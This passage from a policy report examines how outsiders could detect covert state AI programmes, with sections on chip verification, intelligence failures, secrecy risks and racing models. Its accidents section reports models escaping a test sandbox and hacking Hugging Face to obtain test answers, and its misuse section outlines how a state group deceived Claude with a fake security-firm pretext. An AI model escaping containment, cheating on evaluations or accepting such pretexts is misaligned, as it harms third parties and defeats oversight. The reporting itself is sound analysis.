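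The simplest proposed method, which could start at once, is for inspectors to visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. A more advanced method would check each chip's location remotely. A server sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within a thousandth of a second must come from less than 150 kilometres away. Several servers in different places could narrow down the location. But if someone extracted the secret key, another machine could reply in the chip's place.

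Even perfect tracking of new Nvidia chips would miss much of China's supply. Chinese manufacturers, over which the US government has no authority, make about half of the chips in the country. Many of the others were there before anyone proposed tracking them.

American officials have more influence over chips abroad. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a US agency was still mapping how Chinese companies legally rent them. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that new rules took effect on 16 November, requiring overseas data centres that serve companies in China to identify their end users. The rules also add licensing requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. If data centres comply, officials should soon have a much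 better figure for remote access than ChinaTalk's range of 600,000 to 1.8 million, but they cannot tell from a customer's name what the customer is computing.

Inspectors could use compute accounting to check whether a data centre had hidden a large training run. The data centre keeps a register of every job, and the inspectors check a sample by rerunning parts of those jobs on computers that both countries trust. They then add up the hours. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, which gives it 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and the inspectors confirm jobs worth 7.1 million. If each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the remaining 100,000 chip-hours allow about 1.4 × 10²³ operations, less than a three-thousandth of the computation used to train Grok 4. The inspectors would not know what the chips had done in those hours, but they could rule out a large training run.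 Scher and Thiergart warn that it would be hard to find computers that both countries trusted.

Inspectors could also divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips and limit the connections between the groups. During training, chips constantly send one another large updates to the weights, whereas a chatbot only has to send words to its users. Each group could therefore still run a chatbot at normal speed, but the groups could not efficiently train a model together. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could probably do this with small changes to existing technology, though inspectors would need access to the building.

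Baker and colleagues organise the whole field into what they call six layers of verification, each of which could in principle be enough to check compliance:

- security features inside the chips, which could keep a record of what each chip does
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors outside the chips, such as power meters, combined with compute accounting
- protected ways for staff to report violations
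- interviews with staff
- ordinary intelligence work by each country

The first three would give the most direct evidence of what chips are doing, but Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round them until there has been substantial further research. Most of the six also assume that the country has agreed to let inspectors in. Baker and colleagues describe only intelligence work as possibly feasible without the other side's cooperation. The United States and China have no such agreement, so for now each has to rely mainly on its intelligence agencies.

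Inspections can be difficult to use even under a treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, and that country may not refuse. Scher notes that no member has ever used this right.

### Money and staff

The chips for the example run would cost eight times as much as all the PLA's AI contracts with published prices that CSET found for 2023 and 2024, but only about 2 per cent of China's official annual defence budget, which is well over $200 billion. Someone who could see only the annual total would not notice the spending. An intelligence service might learn more from individual payments, and Scher suggests looking for chip rentals and hiring. The service would need access to bank records or to somebody who knew what the payments were for.

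Scher considers the people better evidence. He estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter for frontier AI, few enough for intelligence agencies to track many of them. His paper lists 28 ways of checking compliance and sorts them informally by costs and benefits. For finding covert projects, he puts whistleblowers first. He would offer them money, anonymity and asylum for their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission runs a similar scheme for financial crime, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

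Baker and colleagues point out that success would depend on how many people know about a project and how loyal they are. As a rough illustration, if each person has an independent 0.5 per cent chance of revealing a secret project in any year, a project with 50 people has a 61 per cent chance of staying secret for two years, but one with 300 people has only a 5 per cent chance. If each person's annual chance of revealing it is 0.05 per cent instead, the larger project's chance of staying secret rises to 74 per cent. Nobody knows the right figure for a Chinese military laboratory. People there risk prison if they reveal secrets, and those who flee would usually leave relatives behind in China. An informant may also go to a foreign intelligence service, and the public would then hear nothing.

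AI could reduce the number of scientists who need to know about a secret training programme. Scher expects AI systems to do much of the research within several years, and they are far harder to detect than human researchers because anyone who holds the weights can copy them. A state would still have to build and maintain its data centres.

Intelligence agencies also make mistakes. Scher refers to a 2004 British inquiry into intelligence on weapons of mass destruction for methods of finding covert projects. The inquiry covered successes, including the discovery of A. Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network, and the failure over Iraq, where agencies had reported weapons that did not exist. AI is probably harder for agencies to judge than nuclear weapons. Scher notes that data centres and chips are the only part of AI research with much of a physical presence. Ordinary companies own the same equipment,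 whereas a uranium enrichment plant has far fewer innocent uses.

### Beijing Military City

Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, has suggested that China could be hiding an AGI programme in Beijing Military City, a military complex being built about 20 miles southwest of Beijing. The complex covers about 1,500 acres, ten times the size of the Pentagon, and the Financial Times has reported signs of underground construction there. Military experts expect it to replace the PLA's command centre in the Western Hills, according to Grey Dynamics' *China's Military Ambition Seen in World's Largest Command Center*.

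In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Webster accepts that the complex is probably a command centre but thinks it could also house a giant data centre, perhaps as its main purpose. He argues that the site is large enough and has room to expand, that a command centre gives the army an excuse for heavy security, and that satellites cannot see what is underground. Nearby Qinglong Lake, he says, could supply cooling water and partly mask the heat. He also argues that a state would want all its chips on one very large site, because training slows down when distant data centres have to exchange data.

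He says that his review, which he calls preliminary and non-specialist, found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing at the complex. He adds that a Communist Party committed to such a programme would try to conceal any evidence.

Most of Webster's reasons show that Beijing Military City could hold a data centre, which is also true of many other large sites in China. Its size is less telling than his comparison with Meta suggests, because Meta's planned campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, is larger. Webster writes that the complex is far bigger than the campus, which he puts at about 92 acres. But 92 acres is four million square feet, the floor space that Meta announced for its buildings. The campus's land covers more than 2,000 acres.

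The secrecy and the underground building don't favour his idea either, because a wartime command centre needs both. An analyst could partly check his point about the lake. If the data centre used 217 megawatts and put all its heat into a lake of one square kilometre, the lake would receive about as much heat from the chips as it does from the sun, averaged over day and night. The buildings would look cooler in infrared pictures, but the lake would be noticeably warmer than others nearby, especially in winter. An analyst could compare its temperature and winter ice with those of other lakes over several years.

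Webster's argument about keeping all the chips together partly weakens his own case. If a frontier model needs a single site, that site must have hundreds of megawatts of power and well over 100,000 chips, and foreign intelligence agencies have been watching Beijing Military City since construction began. If Scher and Thiergart are right that distributed training is making separate data centres nearly as good, the state has less need for a giant campus, and Beijing Military City is no more likely a site than hundreds of other places.

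His suggestion would be more convincing if there were evidence of new power lines that could carry hundreds of megawatts, large chip deliveries, or AI researchers moving there. Finding a moderate number of AI chips would not strengthen it, because any modern command centre would probably have some to run models like the ones PLA units already ask for.

### Hiding a site and hiding its purpose

A state can hide the purpose of an AI site much more easily than the site itself. Newspapers printed satellite pictures of Beijing Military City before it was finished, but what the army does inside remains an open question.

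Satellites are good at finding an unknown 217-megawatt data centre. If the chips are in a known data centre, satellite images would show nothing new. Outsiders would have to learn who was using the chips and for what, which would take access to the operator's records or an employee willing to talk. The national chip count would not help either, since a run of Grok 4's size is well within its margin of error.

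Some known data centres would be too small, however. The Wuhan AI Computing Center had a capacity of 400 petaflops in 2024, equal to 400 of the chips in the example, so the run would need about 360 centres like it. China's chips are also of many different makes, and most already have customers. The largest training run by a Chinese company known to outsiders used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a twenty-fifth of the number in the example. A ministry that wanted 145,000 good chips for 100 days would have to take them from companies that are already short of chips, and engineers there would know the chips were gone even if nobody told them why.

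The United States could hide a run's purpose in the same way. The Department of Energy's publicly announced Solstice machine could do about as many operations in two months as Grok 4's training took. If the department used the machine for a classified project during those months, the building would look the same from above and use about as much power as when it ran climate models. The first outsiders to notice would probably be scientists whose computing jobs on the machine had stopped.

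## How secrecy distorts estimates of capability

Nobody outside government has found a covert programme to train a frontier model, in China or anywhere else. This is some evidence that there isn't one, but how strong that evidence is depends on how likely outsiders would have been to notice one.

### What finding nothing is worth

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that China has a secret AI programme. Out of 1,000 possible cases, the programme exists in 100. If outsiders would notice it 80 per cent of the time, they miss it in 20 of those cases, and they also find nothing in the 900 where it doesn't exist. So if they find nothing, the chance that the programme exists is 20 in 920, or about 2 per cent. If they would notice it only 20 per cent of the time, they miss it in 80 cases, and the chance is 80 in 980, or about 8 per cent.

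An intelligence official and a newspaper reader can reasonably hold different estimates of the chance that a secret programme exists, because they have seen different evidence. Suppose both start at 10 per cent. An intelligence agency might have an 80 per cent chance of detecting such a programme, but disclose only a quarter of such discoveries, to protect its sources. An official who has read the agency's files and found no sign of a programme can lower the estimate to 2 per cent. The newspaper reader had only a 20 per cent chance of hearing about a programme if one existed, so hearing nothing should lower the reader's estimate only to 8 per cent.

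More searches help only if they could find something that earlier ones missed. Five independent searches, each with a 20 per cent chance of success, would all miss the programme in about 33 of the 100 worlds, which lowers the estimate to 3.5 per cent. But if five think tanks read the same purchase notices, their work amounts to little more than one search, and the estimate stays close to 8 per cent.

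The example has so far assumed no false alarms, which would make any trace of a programme proof that it exists. Real traces are more ambiguous. An underground building may be a command centre, and a researcher who stops publishing may have gone to work for a hedge fund. The table shows what happens if outsiders sometimes find a convincing trace when no programme exists.

| Chance of noticing a real programme | Chance of a false alarm | Estimate after finding nothing | Estimate after finding a trace |
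|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 2% | 100% |
| 20% | 0% | 8% | 100% |
| 80% | 10% | 2% | 47% |
| 20% | 10% | 9% | 18% |
| 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% |

False alarms hardly change what an analyst should conclude from finding nothing, but they make a trace much weaker evidence that a programme exists. In the last row, a trace is equally likely whether or not the programme exists, so it is worthless as evidence. Most of Webster's reasons for suspecting a hidden AGI programme in Beijing Military City rest on traces that would be almost as likely without one.

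The 10 per cent starting figure is a guess. Someone who starts at 50 per cent would end at 17 per cent after the better search and 44 per cent after the weaker one, so two careful people can see the same lack of evidence and still disagree.

### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could reach the United States from Soviet territory. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged this belief in a "missile gap". *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird) reprints an internal CIA history of the episode. In February 1959 Khrushchev announced that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs, and in June a CIA paper presented the claim as fact.

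By August 1960 American agencies had not positively identified any operational Soviet launch site apart from the known test range, or any troops training to use the missiles. They still forecast hundreds of launchers, based partly on what they thought Soviet planners would want. The US State Department's Office of the Historian has since published their top-secret estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*. The 1960 figures for mid-1961 below come from a CIA memorandum, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

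| Estimate | Soviet ICBM launchers, mid-1961 | Forecast for mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| US Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| US Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Most agencies, September 1961 | 10 to 25 | 75 to 125 |

The head of Army intelligence objected that the lack of sites and troops was itself evidence, and that his colleagues were overestimating because they dismissed it. His Air Force counterpart argued from Soviet doctrine and history that Moscow would want military superiority. The Army's estimate was closer to the truth but also too high.

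In August 1960 the first fully successful Corona satellite brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights. By September 1961 the agencies had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely, according to the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). That was enough to rule out a large force. If ten launch complexes had been scattered at random, the chance of all ten being in the half without good coverage would have been about one in a thousand. A single complex would have had an even chance of escaping notice, so the agencies allowed for a few they had missed. The Air Force still disagreed and put the force at about 50 launchers.

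The argument that China must have a secret frontier programme because it would want one has the same weakness as the Air Force's argument about missiles. Some of the other causes of the missile overestimate are also present, including secrecy and boastful announcements. But analysts could use satellite images to correct the missile estimate because launch complexes resembled the ones at the test range, whereas a data centre that trains a secret model looks like any other data centre.

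### Iraq's weapons

In October 2002, American agencies judged with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. They thought it probably had at least 100 tonnes of chemical agents and possibly as much as 500. United Nations inspectors carried out more than 700 inspections over the next few months and found no such stockpile. After the American-led invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stocks in 1991.

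An earlier underestimate contributed to this mistake. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq's nuclear programme was much further advanced than Western agencies had believed. Analysts didn't want to miss something again, and they tended to treat missing evidence as a sign that Iraq was good at hiding things. In 2002 they stated with high confidence that they were failing to detect parts of its weapons programmes. They also believed that Iraq made biological weapons in mobile laboratories, relying heavily on an Iraqi refugee in Germany, codenamed Curveball, who later admitted that he had made the story up.

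DeepSeek's success in January 2025 surprised many people in Washington, who may now be too quick to believe in other Chinese breakthroughs that nobody has seen. A lack of evidence for a secret programme is not evidence that it exists, however well it might be hidden. If a programme would certainly leave no trace, finding nothing is equally likely whether or not it exists, so someone who thought it 10 per cent likely before looking should still think so afterwards. In Iraq, inspectors' results could have corrected the estimate before the war, but no inspectors are counting chips in China or the United States.

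### The Soviet biological weapons programme

Western agencies underestimated the Soviet biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons and then expanded its programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, a network of institutes that appeared to do civilian medical research. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. US officials suspected a weapons accident, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible.

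The agencies knew something was wrong but badly underestimated its scale, which they learned only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, left for the United States in 1992 and said the organisation had employed about 30,000 people.

If each of those 30,000 people had had a 0.05 per cent chance of revealing the programme in any year, about 15 would have done so every year. Yet no senior insider defected for roughly 15 years. Most employees probably knew only about their own work, and Soviet citizens could not easily leave the country. A large staff is therefore less likely to expose a secret programme in a closed state than in California. China today is somewhere in between, since many of its AI researchers have studied or worked abroad, though some now need permission to travel.

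The Soviet biological weapons programme is a good comparison for a security service that fine-tunes a hacking model. In both cases ordinary civilian work provides cover, and outsiders can't tell from the equipment what people are doing with it. The comparison works less well for a very large training run, because AI chips are scarce. Biopreparat could buy fermenters without leaving the Soviet medical industry short of them.

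### What each kind of evidence misses

Most of what outsiders know about state AI comes from six kinds of evidence. Each leaves out something different, and several can lead outsiders to overestimate or underestimate capability.

| Evidence | What it misses | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers | Work that the researchers may not publish | Too low for secret work, too high if researchers oversell their results |
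| Purchase records | Secret contracts, and whether the product works | Too low for spending, too high for ability |
| Job advertisements and staff profiles | People who transfer quietly or hide their employer | Usually too low, but a sensitive-sounding job may be harmless |
| Leaks | Programmes whose staff stay silent, and dull facts that nobody leaks | Too high when one source supplies many stories, too low when nobody talks |
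| Tests of released models | Models that a developer keeps private | Too low |
| Official assessments | Whatever agencies don't know or won't publish | Either way, as the historical cases show |

Tests of released models are the most reliable evidence of capability because other people can repeat them, but they can't reveal anything about a model the testers never had. A leak from an employee who had used a secret model could establish that it exists, but outsiders might have no way to check the employee's claims about how good it was.

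Errors in opposite directions don't necessarily cancel. An analyst who undercounts a programme's researchers by relying on public papers, and who also trusts an exaggerated leak about their results, will conclude that the programme is smaller and more capable than it is.

### CSET's proposal for a standing watch

An organisation that watched China's AI research all the time would have a better chance of noticing something than one that looked only when a story broke. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *China's Advanced AI Research*, propose such a system, which they call a "watchboard", and describe a pilot version at CSET. It relies entirely on public sources and would work like this:

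1. Researchers build a database of Chinese scientists and institutes, including who writes papers with whom.
2. They list signs of progress towards general AI and choose between 100 and 200 search terms in Chinese and English, some of which are scientists' names.
3. Software regularly searches the database, collections of academic papers, news feeds and the internet for these terms.
4. Analysts who read Chinese look at the results and decide which ones matter.

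Hannas and colleagues want to prevent overreaction as well as surprise, and they cite the missile gap as a warning. They also point out that since 1958 China has run a network for following foreign science, aimed mostly at the United States. They think it is a hundred to a thousand times larger than American efforts.

The CSET team counts Xiamen University as an early success. A 2017 survey of AGI projects around the world had dropped a project there. In 2021 the team found that the university had a new AI institute, had written 93 papers with the technology company Tencent, and employed a professor who had talked about the "key to AGI". The team did not find an especially active AGI programme, but wrote that this was probably "a distinction without a difference". This reasoning does little to avoid false alarms, because many universities with a large AI department would produce a similar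 list. The team would need to run the same search on some of them to know how unusual Xiamen was.

Hannas and colleagues missed a more important development in Wuhan. When they added up government grants for brain-related AI, they left out two grants to scientists in the city as outliers. One was for $10.2 million, almost 90 times the average. They also missed the opening of the Wuhan AI Computing Center in May 2021, and realised the city's importance only after further announcements. They acknowledge these mistakes and ask what else they might be missing.

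Everything the pilot missed in Wuhan was public, so it would be even less likely to notice a secret programme. But a watchboard that had followed the same 2,000 scientists for several years could still help, because its analysts would know how many normally stop publishing in a year and could tell whether thirty stopping at once was unusual. That requires steady funding and staff, which the pilot did not yet have in 2022.

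### The 2026 threat assessment

American intelligence agencies can use both secret and public sources, but they publish very little about how they reach their conclusions on Chinese AI. Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, presented their annual threat assessment to the Senate on 18 March 2026. In her prepared remarks, published in ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), she called China "the most capable competitor" in AI and said it aimed to replace the United States as the global leader by 2030. The assessment attributes China's rapid adoption of AI to its talent, data, government funding and foreign partnerships, as quoted in Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026).

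Gabbard's statement contains no estimate of how far behind China is, how many chips it has or what its government spends on AI. She did not mention secret Chinese models or name a laboratory. She did give numbers on other subjects, including estimates that the Islamic State had between 12,000 and 18,000 members and that the number of missiles able to reach the United States would grow from over 3,000 to over 16,000 by 2035.

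Her main claims about China are still plausible. Public rankings support the first claim, and China's published plan has included the 2030 target since 2017. But a reader who already knew the rankings and the plan would have learned very little about China's abilities from her remarks. Her silence about secret models is only weak evidence that the agencies know of none, because they might keep such a discovery classified.

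Kozlowskyj (2026), in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, says the 2026 assessment was the first with a separate section on technology. She criticises it for not mentioning Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, two major Chinese hacking campaigns against American infrastructure. Montgomery and Yang (2026), in *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong*, also think it understates the threat from America's adversaries. Defense One notes that it has no meaningful discussion of AI in disinformation or election interference, and that the Trump administration had been dismantling efforts to counter both. If politics influenced that omission, it made the threat look smaller in the published assessment.

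A small discrepancy shows how claims can become more specific when they are retold. Gabbard's prepared remarks, as published by ODNI, mention that "cyber actors" used an AI tool in an extortion campaign in August 2025, without naming a country. Defense One reported that she had described an operation run by China. She may have added the attribution to China at the hearing.

### Who gains from a high or low estimate

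Estimates of a foreign threat affect budgets, which gives the people who make them a reason to prefer high or low figures. In 1960 the highest estimate of Soviet missiles came from the Air Force, which stood to gain most from a large Soviet force. Bird and Bird write that each service expected the estimates to affect its share of defence spending. This gave the Army and Navy a reason to prefer lower figures, and theirs were more accurate. An estimator's interest in the result is therefore a reason to check the evidence, but it doesn't show that the estimate is wrong.

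Members of Congress who want restrictions on Chinese AI have a similar reason to publicise alarming findings. So do security companies, whose customers pay for protection. The Cipher Brief, a security news site, quotes Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec, who points out that China has models outsiders can't examine. Perez concludes that the real gap with the United States "may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest". His conclusion is reasonable and doesn't exaggerate the threat, but it can't be disproved by testing public models.

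Chinese organisations have reasons both to overstate and to understate their capabilities. An institute that wants another grant may exaggerate its results, and a local official may repeat the exaggeration to impress Beijing. A company worried about American sanctions may hide its work for the army. Chinese diplomats want foreigners to be less alarmed. StratNews Global's *China Remains Top Military, Cyber Threat To U.S* reports that when American agencies published their previous assessment, in 2025, embassy spokesman Liu Pengyu said Washington had long "hyped up" the threat from China. Despite these incentives, DeepSeek admitted to a larger lag than its own test scores implied.

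Outsiders can't check claims that rest on classified evidence, such as the annex to the House committees' November 2026 report. A classified annex may contain proof, but it may also contain reasons for doubt, which many readers overlook because they assume that secret evidence must be stronger than what they have seen. In the top-secret missile estimate of 1960, the agencies admitted that they had little direct evidence of production or deployment. The secret 2002 estimate on Iraq contained doubts and dissents that the government left out of the public version.

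### Models that companies keep to themselves

Companies also keep models secret, so they may differ from states only in degree. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, explain that leading American developers use and test each major model internally for months before releasing it. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 but kept back a model that had reached gold-medal standard on a famous mathematics competition. Delaney and Acharya expect companies to hold back more models, because a model that speeds up AI research is worth more to a company if its rivals can't use it. The most capable models could then be hidden from the public and policymakers.

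Delaney and Acharya are right that a model can be secret without state involvement. Anyone suspicious of China because Alibaba may have unreleased models should be equally suspicious of OpenAI. The main difference between a company's secrecy and an intelligence agency's is that the company normally wants to sell its best model eventually, while the agency may never release one. A company that permanently kept its best model for its own research would be much more like the agency.

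Public comparisons also leave out unreleased models. Suppose released Chinese models are six months behind released American ones. If American companies hold each model back for five months and Chinese companies for two, the gap between their best internal models is nine months (6 + 5 − 2). If the delays are reversed, the gap is three months (6 + 2 − 5). Companies don't publish these delays consistently, so the true gap could be several months larger or smaller than the measured one, even if neither government has a secret model.

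## How secrecy changes the risks

Secrecy affects how much harm a model can do and how accurately outsiders can judge it. An intelligence agency's model might be harder to steal than an identical one at a company, but fewer people would notice if it malfunctioned or somebody misused it. Secrecy can also change how rival governments behave, because they have to guess what they are competing against.

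### Accidents

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, and had reduced their refusals to measure their full ability. OpenAI (2026) explains that the test ran in an isolated environment whose only route to the internet was a proxy server for fetching software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the proxy and used it to get online. They then inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to the test, and broke into its database to get them. One of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so no customer had tried it.

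Hugging Face detected the break-in and announced it first. On 21 July OpenAI said that its models were responsible, which prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company checked 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems, belonging to three organisations. The earliest dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed. In one run, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real computers ran it within about an hour. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that supplied the test, the prompt had wrongly stated that the model had no internet access.

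Break-ins occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, though this rate is rough because four of the six runs used the same scenario. A secret programme with the same failure rate and only 1,000 test runs would have about a 4 per cent chance of seeing a break-in, so it could deploy its model without learning that break-ins were possible. More importantly, Anthropic found its own failures because OpenAI had admitted to one, and a secret programme's failures would not prompt anyone else to look.

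The Soviet government could not admit the cause of the 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk without admitting to its banned weapons programme, so for years it blamed contaminated meat. A doctor who believed this would have looked for people who had eaten the meat, when the people in most danger lived downwind. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites the leak, which it misdates to 1982, as a case of military research that harmed people outside the programme. A government with a covert AI programme would have a similar problem. If its model broke into a hospital's computers, the government could not warn the hospital without revealing that the model existed.

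Companies are less open than this contrast suggests. OpenAI could hardly have kept the incident quiet once Hugging Face had announced it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models had also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems. OpenAI invited the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to investigate, but asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The outside review therefore largely left out the weeks when the warning signs appeared. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to METR and Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important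 to their conclusions.

Even so, the investigators published 91 pages and OpenAI another 37, far more than any intelligence agency has released about a failure of its AI. Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence that a company will sometimes report what it could have hidden, because the victims it reached had not noticed the attacks. Anthropic also used the announcement to argue that its incidents were less serious than OpenAI's.

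A secret programme might avoid such accidents by using a truly isolated network, since all of these break-ins needed the internet. But an agency that wants to hack foreign computers eventually has to connect its model to them, and a faulty model that analyses air-defence alerts can cause a disaster without an internet connection.

### Misuse

The best-documented case of a state-backed group using a frontier model for espionage came to light because the group used a company's servers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that the company calls GTG-1002 and considers Chinese and state-sponsored. In September 2025 Anthropic noticed the group using Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. The group got into a handful of them. A typical attack went like this:

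1. A human operator chose a target and told Claude that it was helping a legitimate security firm test its defences.
2. Claude scanned the target's systems, found a flaw and wrote code to exploit it, which took between one and four hours.
3. The operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approved the attack.
4. Claude broke in, collected passwords and tried them on other systems.
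5. It copied data and sorted it by its value to an intelligence service, and the operator decided what to keep.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the practical work. Claude also made things up, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its claims.

The group had split the campaign into small tasks that each looked harmless. A victim could see at most the attack on its own network, and might not have known that an AI was involved. Anthropic's servers had handled the requests for every target, sometimes several a second, so its investigators could link the attacks. Over ten days they mapped the campaign, banned the accounts and warned victims and the authorities. Anthropic's report does not name the victims or explain how the investigators identified the group as Chinese, so outsiders have to take the company's word for both.

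If the group had run a model on its own network, no company would have had a record of its requests or been able to ban its accounts. The group could also have trained away the model's refusals instead of inventing a security firm to get around them. Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only how people use Claude. Companies also can't see how their models are used when an American agency runs them on an isolated network.

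Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, including the Chinese military buyers who wanted DeepSeek for a cyber range, escapes monitoring by the company that made it. A secret state model therefore adds to the danger of unmonitored use only if it is better than those models. GTG-1002 used Claude in 2025 despite the risk that an American company would catch it, which suggests that the group had nothing as good, though it may have been a contractor without access to its government's best tools.

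Victims can also detect attacks, as Hugging Face did, but the two victims that Anthropic reached show that this is unreliable. Companies' records remain useful against attackers who keep using their services. Malpedia, a catalogue of research on malicious software, lists 37 tracked groups under Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse.

### Abuse of power at home

A leader who wants to spy on every political opponent normally needs thousands of people, any of whom might refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. With an AI model, a few dozen loyal people may be enough. Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to stop them, because a court can act only if someone brings a case, which requires evidence of harm, and a legislature can cut off funding only for a programme it knows about.

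The United States has several checks on secret programmes. The law requires the president to keep the intelligence committees of the House and Senate informed, although he can tell only eight congressional leaders about the most sensitive covert operations. Congress approves secret budgets, a special court reviews surveillance for foreign intelligence inside the country, and inspectors general investigate misconduct within agencies. The president can remove inspectors general, and in January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen, including the one at the Defense Department.

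Staff can also report abuses. Scher cites a 1973 order in which the CIA's director, James Schlesinger, told all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. The following year, newspapers revealed illegal spying on Americans, and the investigations that followed led Congress to set up its permanent intelligence committees.

These checks have failed before. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not prove that the government had monitored them. That June, documents leaked by Edward Snowden revealed a separate programme that collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. A secret court had repeatedly approved the programme, and the intelligence committees knew about it. When an ordinary appeals court was able to examine it in 2015, the judges ruled that Congress had never authorised it.

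China's checks on power mostly protect the leadership from its subordinates. The PLA answers to the Party's Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, and Party inspectors can investigate generals and security officials. Courts work under Party leadership, and the national legislature has no publicly known role in overseeing individual secret programmes. A general who secretly built an AI system for his own use would be taking a great risk, but no court would stop Xi from having one built. A secret model could help a small group in the United States avoid checks that otherwise apply to it. China's leaders already face few such checks, so a secret model would mainly reduce the number of people whose cooperation they need.

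Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, rate the risk of harmful values or an authoritarian regime becoming permanent as high if the US government runs a national AI project. They rate it as moderate under the three alternatives they consider, including one in which companies remain in charge. These ratings are informal judgements, and both researchers want governments to be able to halt frontier AI altogether. No government is known to have used a secret frontier model against its own citizens, so the argument relies on evidence from older kinds of surveillance.

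Leaving the best models with companies wouldn't remove the danger either. A chief executive with sole access to a very powerful model would not have to brief an intelligence committee about it, and could dismiss an employee who objected. An American agency with a secret model is subject to more formal oversight than an American company with one.

### Racing

Governments may also take more risks if they don't know how far ahead their rivals are. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. Two formal models examine whether knowing a rival's progress makes a race safer.

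Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. The model works as follows:

- Each team has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and μ. The larger μ is, the more ability matters compared with cutting corners.
- Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.
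- The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise there is a disaster.
- A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, with e = 1 and μ = 3. Team A has a capability of 2.0 and team B has 1.6, and both know these figures. If A chooses complete safety, it scores 1.0, and B can beat that by lowering its safety level to 0.59 and scoring 1.01. A then has to cut its own safety, and B responds. They stop when A's safety level is 0.4 and its score is 1.6, because B can match that only by taking no precautions, which would guarantee a disaster. A wins, with a 60 per cent chance of disaster.

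If each team knows only its own capability, its best choice is a safety level of half that capability, up to a maximum of 1. A chooses 1 and scores 1.0, while B chooses 0.8 and scores 0.8. A wins without any risk of disaster because neither team knew the other's capability.

Ignorance of a rival's capability can also cause a disaster. If A's capability is 1.2 and B's is 0.1, and neither knows the other's, A chooses a safety level of 0.6 and wins with a 40 per cent chance of disaster. If A had known how weak B was, it could have been completely safe and still won.

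Public information is therefore dangerous when the teams are close, and private information is dangerous when the winner is weak. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues average over all possible capabilities. For two teams they give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity and μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
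| e = 0.5, μ = 3 | 0% | 8% | 16% |
| e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
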